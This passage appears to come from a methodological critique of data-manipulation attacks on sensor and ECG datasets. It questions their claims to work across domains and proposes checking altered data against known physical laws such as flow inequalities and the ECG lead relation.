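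The shuffle attack has a similar limit. Flek and colleagues call it "equally applicable for other domains" after testing it on six datasets, but they warn that it becomes volatile when data are scarce. Preserving the distribution of each feature is a much weaker condition in some fields than in others. For example, shuffling a set of digit images can preserve the distribution of every pixel and still produce images that look like noise.

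Ghosh and colleagues describe their benchmark as "dataset-agnostic", which is fair for the software, since users can load another plant's data, list the actuators and run the attack. The correlations will adapt to the new data, but they will not be equivalent to that plant's conservation laws.

A better test of a general claim would check whether the altered data obey a known law that the attack does not enforce. For CorrShift, one could check the altered readings from the water-treatment testbed against the three flow inequalities that Li and colleagues derived from its pipes. For an ECG attack, one could check whether lead II still equals the sum of leads I and III. Unaltered data would show how often normal measurement error breaks the law. If the altered data break it much more often, the attack does not preserve the physical constraints of the new field.
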